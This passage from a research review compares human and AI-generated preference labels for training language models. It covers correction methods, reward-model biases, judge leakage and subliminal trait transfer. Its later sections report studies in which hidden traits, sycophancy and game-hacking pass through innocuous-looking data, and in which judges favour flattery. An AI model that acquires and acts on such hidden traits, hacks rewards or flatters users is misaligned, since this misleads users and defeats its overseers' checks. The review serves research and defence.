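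Let $B$ be the difference between the average gradient from AI labels and the average gradient from human labels. Both AI gradients have the same average, so moving weight between them changes the noise but not the bias. The bias of the mixture is $(1-a)B$, and only $a = 1$ removes it.

Removing it has a price. With $a = 1$ and unlimited AI labels, the variance can't fall below $S/n$, where $n$ is the number of human-labelled pairs in the step and

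$$S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

In this formula, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of single-pair gradients from human and AI labels, and $C$ is their covariance. $S$ is the part of the variation in the human gradients that the AI gradients can't predict. Dorner and colleagues found the same limit for estimating a share.

A smaller $a$ lets in some bias but relies less on the noisy human gradient. For the best choice of $b$, the expected squared error is $(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2S/n$, which is lowest at

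$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

If the judge is accurate, $B$ is small and the method trains almost entirely on AI labels. If the judge is badly biased or human labels are plentiful, $a$ approaches 1.

The same arithmetic applies to an estimated share, which is easier to picture than a gradient. In the running example, $B$ is 9 percentage points and $S$ is about 0.19.

| Human labels | Best $a$ | Bias that remains | Typical error with $a = 1$ | Typical error with best $a$ |
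|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 6.7 points | 15.3 points | 7.8 points |
| 50 | 0.68 | 2.8 points | 6.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |

Accepting bias helps when there are few human labels and makes little difference when there are 500. But the developer doesn't know $B$, and an estimate from 50 human labels has a standard error of 7 points, which is too imprecise to show which compromise is best. ABC-Align estimates the necessary quantities during training. It splits each batch of human-labelled pairs in half and compares the halves, so that noise in the batch isn't mistaken for bias.

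The batch size also matters. Frankel and colleagues' DPO runs used 8 human-labelled pairs per step, and the method balances bias against noise one step at a time. Over thousands of steps, much of the noise cancels, but the bias keeps pushing the updates in the same direction. In their convergence bound, smaller training steps reduce the contribution of noise but not of bias.

They also describe a variant that keeps a running estimate of $B$ and subtracts the part that remains in the mixture. They prove that the bias then shrinks to zero, but the bound is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The proof also assumes new human-labelled pairs at every step, but a developer with 500 pairs would have to reuse them.

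### How ABC-Align performed

Frankel and colleagues first trained reward models on 80,000 preference pairs, changing only the final scoring layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They kept the trusted label on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and randomly flipped the labels on 5% to 20% of the others. In the hardest setting, with 1% trusted labels and 20% flips, the reward model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

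Random flips favour a method that tolerates bias, because they weaken preferences without reversing them, and a reward model can still pick the preferred answer if the direction is right. A second test is more relevant because its AI labels came from other reward models, some of them biased towards long or heavily formatted answers. The table gives accuracy with 5% trusted labels. The last two rows come from a separate experiment that fine-tuned a whole language model with DPO and again used random flips, at a rate of 10%.

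| Source of AI labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 82% agreement with people | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Reward model, 74% agreement | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Reward model, 66% agreement | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Untrained model, 50% agreement | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DPO, 5% trusted labels | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
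| DPO, 30% trusted labels | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

ABC-Align came first in every row, and pooling the labels did worse than ignoring the AI labels once agreement fell to 66%. Some of the results are hard to explain. ABC-Align did better with the judge at 74% agreement than with the one at 82%. It also gained 5 points using labels from an untrained model, which matched people's labels no more often than chance. It can hardly have learned what people prefer from those labels. The gain may have come from smaller, steadier training steps, or partly from chance, since accuracy on 2,000 held-out pairs has a margin of error of about 2 points.

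Another experiment by Frankel and colleagues separates the benefit of allowing bias from the benefit of good tuning. With 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, they tried a range of fixed mixtures. The best biased mixture reached about 69% and the best unbiased one about 67%. When the methods chose their own settings during training, ABC-Align reached 68% and PP-SSL only 64%. The best fixed setting for PP-SSL would have cut that gap from 4 points to about 1, so most of ABC-Align's advantage in this experiment came from PP-SSL's poor choice of setting.

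The third application was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of school mathematics problems when 5% of the scores were trusted and 75.2% when 30% were, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with PP-SSL.

The trusted signal in that test was an automatic check of the answer, which involves no human preference. The DPO test used UltraFeedback, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that its preference labels come from AI feedback. So only the reward-model experiments give direct evidence on correcting AI labels with human ones.

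### Who bears the remaining bias?

Debiased DPO and ABC-Align accept different kinds of error. Debiased DPO can be badly wrong in any one training run, but because it is unbiased, its errors average out over repeated human samples. ABC-Align is usually closer to the target, but it keeps some of the judge's bias, which skews every training run in the same direction. If the judge undervalues what one group of users wants, those users lose out in every model the developer trains.

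How much they lose depends on the size of the group, because both methods optimise an average. Suppose 1% of pairs concern emergencies, the AI judge chooses caution there 60 percentage points less often than people do, and its errors cancel out everywhere else. The overall bias is then only 0.6 points. With 500 human labels and $S$ as before, the best $a$ is about 0.09, so the method leaves 91% of the bias. The share of cautious choices would be off by about half a point overall, but by 55 points in emergencies.

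Debiased DPO is designed to remove that bias, but a random sample of 500 pairs would include only about five emergencies, so the correction for them would have a standard error of more than 20 points. Although the correction would be right on average over many samples, a developer who trains one model using one sample could get a correction that is far off.

Frankel and colleagues report separate results for easy and hard comparisons in a simulation with 50 human labels and 5,000 AI labels. ABC-Align's gains were larger on the hard comparisons. Because the subgroups were split by difficulty, the result doesn't show how well the method works for a minority of users or a rare topic.

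Collecting more human labels where the stakes are high would help with either method, but someone would have to specify the high-stakes group in advance. If people judged 200 emergencies and the developer chose a separate $a$ for them, the best value would be 0.997, leaving a bias of about 0.2 points. With debiased DPO, the developer would also need selection weights to keep the extra emergencies from distorting the rest of the correction.

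Even a perfect correction only reproduces the average of the human labels. Older users who mostly prefer direct answers would still get a model that follows the overall preference for caution. For safety, Liu, Shi and Sun point to methods that try to guarantee, with high probability, that the rate of harmful responses stays below a set limit. A developer could apply such a limit separately to emergencies, so that good results on common questions couldn't make up for failures there.

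## Do fidelity measures predict what the trained model learns?

Checks on the data often predict which way training will move a model, but seldom how far. A small flaw in the labels can become a large flaw in the model or have almost no effect. The model can also learn a trait that no comparison between synthetic data and human judgments would have revealed.

### Why the size of an error changes

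In theory, a developer can calculate how an error in the labels carries over. Under the penalised objective behind RLHF and DPO, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a cautious or a direct answer, and a share $s$ of the labels favour caution. The trained model's odds of writing a cautious answer are then $(s/(1-s))^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often it would do so.

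| Labels that favour caution | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (people in the running example) | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 69% (AI judge in the running example) | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |

An error in the AI labels affects the trained model most when it changes which answer most labels favour. The 9-point error in the running example grows to 14 points when $\beta$ is 0.5. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a common choice, it shrinks to less than 2 points because both sets of labels produce a model that is nearly always cautious. But if 45% of human labels and 55% of AI labels favour caution, a $\beta$ of 0.1 turns a 10-point error into a 76-point one.

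Random errors can have little effect on the trained model for the same reason. Flipping 40% of the labels at random, as in the tests of debiased DPO, turns a 90–10 preference into 58–42. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model trained to the theoretical optimum would still give the preferred answer 96% of the time. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and a real model chooses among many answers, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

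### Small tilts that reward models exaggerate

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models and AI judges rely on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. To get pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both answers in each pair were rewrites, so side effects of rewriting would largely cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

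The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Neither figure shows a flaw by itself, because a reward model that had learned a mild 60–40 preference for lists would still score the list higher every time if nothing else differed. Comparing the models with people is more informative. The models contradicted the human majority in only 12.6% of pairs on structure, because people liked the lists too, but in more than half on jargon and on vagueness. The average over the five features was 39.4%. AI judges had a different weakness. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

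All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer used a list, that answer was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A developer who ranked features by these imbalances would have worried about lists and probably ignored jargon, even though the reward models differed most from people on jargon.

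On the controlled pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Noise in the human votes could weaken a correlation but is unlikely to reverse its sign.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to prefer the other answer. The models' average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did, and the correction taught them to penalise something people liked.

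These tests covered reward models and judges, so they don't show how biased a finished assistant would be. By the formula above, even the 54.4% preference for jargon could produce a model that uses jargon 85% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### A flaw that fades

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, looked at whether the number of models supplying the synthetic answers matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a set of questions paired with human answers, answers from a Llama model alone, or a mixture of answers from four models.

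One measure of the data, perplexity, did predict the result. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of similar-sized models and 7.0 on human answers, the least predictable of the three. The fine-tuned models' answers followed the same order, with an average perplexity of 1.26 for training data from one source, 1.38 for several sources and 2.68 for people.

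The same measure poorly predicted self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Earlier studies had linked this bias to low perplexity, so one might expect a model trained on its own predictable answers to favour them more. The table shows how much higher each model rated its own news summaries than other summaries, where 0 means no preference.

| Fine-tuning data | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
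|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Answers from one model of the same size | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Answers from four models of similar size | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Self-preference fell in every case, and it fell most after training on human answers. The figure of −0.013 may be less impressive than it looks, because after training on human answers the smaller model chose every source's summaries almost exactly half the time. A judge that had lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones would do the same.

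Variety in the data didn't reliably predict safety. Schaffelder and Gatt sent the models harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safeguards, and counted answers that were both harmful and well written. For the larger model tested, answers from a single small model were the most damaging training data. When the source models were larger, single-source data did less damage and mixed-source data did more. Llama 3.1 70B scored both harm and quality, although it was closely related to the models tested.

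### What the same money buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to give helpful answers or summarise posts, first by fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then by using DPO on the preference pairs.

For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played the user and wrote two candidate answers. Qwen3-32B compared them 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. A helpfulness pair cost about 1 cent, nearly all of it for judging, and a summary pair cost about 2 cents. The researchers assumed that a human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. For $1,000, a developer could buy about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs or 769 human ones.

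gpt-oss-20b scored the trained models by comparing their answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. Models trained on human helpfulness data of the same value changed little. Human data didn't catch up on helpfulness until spending reached $13,000, when it passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, it stayed behind for all three models. Llama, for example, reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

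A fidelity measure could not have predicted these curves, because it describes the quality of the data and the outcome also depended on the amount. Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, although the extra pairs came from the same generator and judge. The share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. In contrast, Qwen improved with more human summary data, as its win rate dropped from 41% to 20% after 230 pairs but rose to 53% after 12,000.

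Combining the sources rarely helped. Banerjee and colleagues tried mixtures that spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data, and almost none had a better average than the better source alone. They simply pooled the pairs, whereas the correction methods in the previous section use human labels to measure the AI judge's error.

Models trained on one human source, the Reddit-based dataset SHP, performed worse than before training. In SHP, a comment counts as preferred if it earned a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. No one compared the answers for this purpose, and scores also reflect humour and visibility. Filtering by topic and score didn't solve the problem. The judge may also partly explain the poor results, since Wedgwood and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users less than half the time.

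### Why a model's verdict isn't enough

The evidence on the judges in the fixed-budget study concerns two different models. Qwen3-32B supplied the training labels, and gpt-oss-20b scored the results.

| Agreement | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B's votes with its own majority label | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| First annotator with gpt-oss-20b | 72% | 78% |
| Second annotator with gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 66% |
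| The two annotators with each other | 80% | 60% |

The first row shows only that the labels were repeatable. The other rows compare the scoring judge with two human annotators, both of whom co-wrote the study. These comparisons used 50 answer pairs per task, so each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points or more. Banerjee and colleagues report no comparison with people for Qwen3-32B, which produced the labels the models learned from.

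A win rate from an AI judge therefore can't show that human judgments survived training. If the labelling judge and the scoring judge share a preference that people don't, training towards that preference raises the score without improving the answers. Length is unlikely to explain the scores here, though the judges could share some other preference. Models trained on synthetic helpfulness data averaged 82 tokens per answer, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3, the strongest human source.

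Having people score the answers would remove that problem, but an overall win rate would still hide differences between groups, such as the younger and older users in the earlier example.

### Judges that favour their own students

The risk of circular evaluation is greatest when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then had the original three models judge the students' answers to benchmark questions.

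The leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds that student's average win rate across both judges. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. If the average win rate were 50%, a student would win about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other model did. More distant relationships between teacher and judge produced less leakage.

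| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, with no safe threshold, and was worse for subjective questions than for mathematics. It was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the teachers only labelled pairs of answers for DPO. Most of the effect seems to come from the wording of the answers. When another model rewrote the students' answers in a neutral style, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

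Teaching the student wasn't enough to cause measurable leakage. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. However, the score compares two judges, so it would also be near zero if both favoured the same features.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the teacher 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it is biased is therefore a weak safeguard. Banerjee and colleagues reduced the risk by using models from different companies for labelling and scoring, but the studies of correlated errors show such models can still make the same mistakes.

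### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on the numbers without showing it the instruction. After training, the student chose cats much more often when asked to name its favourite animal.

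Reviewers would find nothing objectionable in such data. The trait can also be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on a teacher's numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes.

The trait passes on most strongly when teacher and student share a base model, and the effect is usually weak or absent between different models. Whether the trait appears can also depend on the student's system prompt. Nief and colleagues used a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT while training it to prefer wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen, so a test using only the Qwen prompt would have missed the trait.

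What a model learns can depend on the training method. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and absent when they trained all the parameters, and concluded that LoRA was responsible for the transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that middling ranks had the strongest transfer only because every rank used the same learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best.

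They also trained students in different ways on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 add-on. With 500,000 sequences, every method they tried transferred the preference strongly. Because the 3% and 87% results came from the same data, no score calculated from the data alone could have predicted both.

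### Hidden signals in preference labels

Preference labels can carry a trait even when the biased model writes none of the text being labelled. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt and used a second copy as the judge. They measured how much telling the judge to love an animal changed the probability it gave each sequence. They then labelled the sequence that gained most as preferred and the one that gained least as rejected.

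After DPO on these labels, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points lower. The effect was weaker for pandas. The main experiment needed access to the judge's probabilities, so it doesn't show that an ordinary AI judge would leak traits this way by accident.

A related method, logit-linear selection, leaves the labels unchanged. It scores existing preference pairs by how well they fit a hidden instruction and keeps those that fit best. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used it to select 25,000 pairs that fit an instruction to be sycophantic from a set of 740,000. DPO on those pairs made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model used for selection. Checking the labels against human ones would not expose this bias, because it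 comes from which pairs were left out, and every selected pair could still have the label people would give it.

$\beta$ mattered here too. Feng and colleagues found that students barely acquired the hidden trait in one dataset when $\beta$ was 0.02 and acquired it more strongly when $\beta$ was raised from 0.04 to 0.16. By the formula at the start of this section, a higher $\beta$ stops training from exaggerating an ordinary majority preference, so raising $\beta$ can reduce that error while making students acquire hidden traits more strongly.

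### Using the student model to check the data

Hidden traits are easier to find using the model that will be trained on the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's internal activations over the training examples and added that average to its activations while it answered test questions. Keyword searches and GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in the data. This method usually predicted the direction in which training would change the model's behavior, but its estimate of the size of the change could be far off.

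| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction for New York City was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried the added signal at a range of strengths and took the best result, which may make the method look more accurate than it would be in use.

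Hu and colleagues instead searched for the system prompt that would make the training data most probable. They first optimised a prompt made of numbers rather than words, then had the same model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best predicted the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The method was less reliable when the researchers had altered the teacher's activations instead of giving it an instruction, and on the sycophancy data it worked for only some models.

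The method also recovered the animal from data that barely changed Llama students under ordinary training. But when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt during training and testing, the students did learn the preference from the same data.
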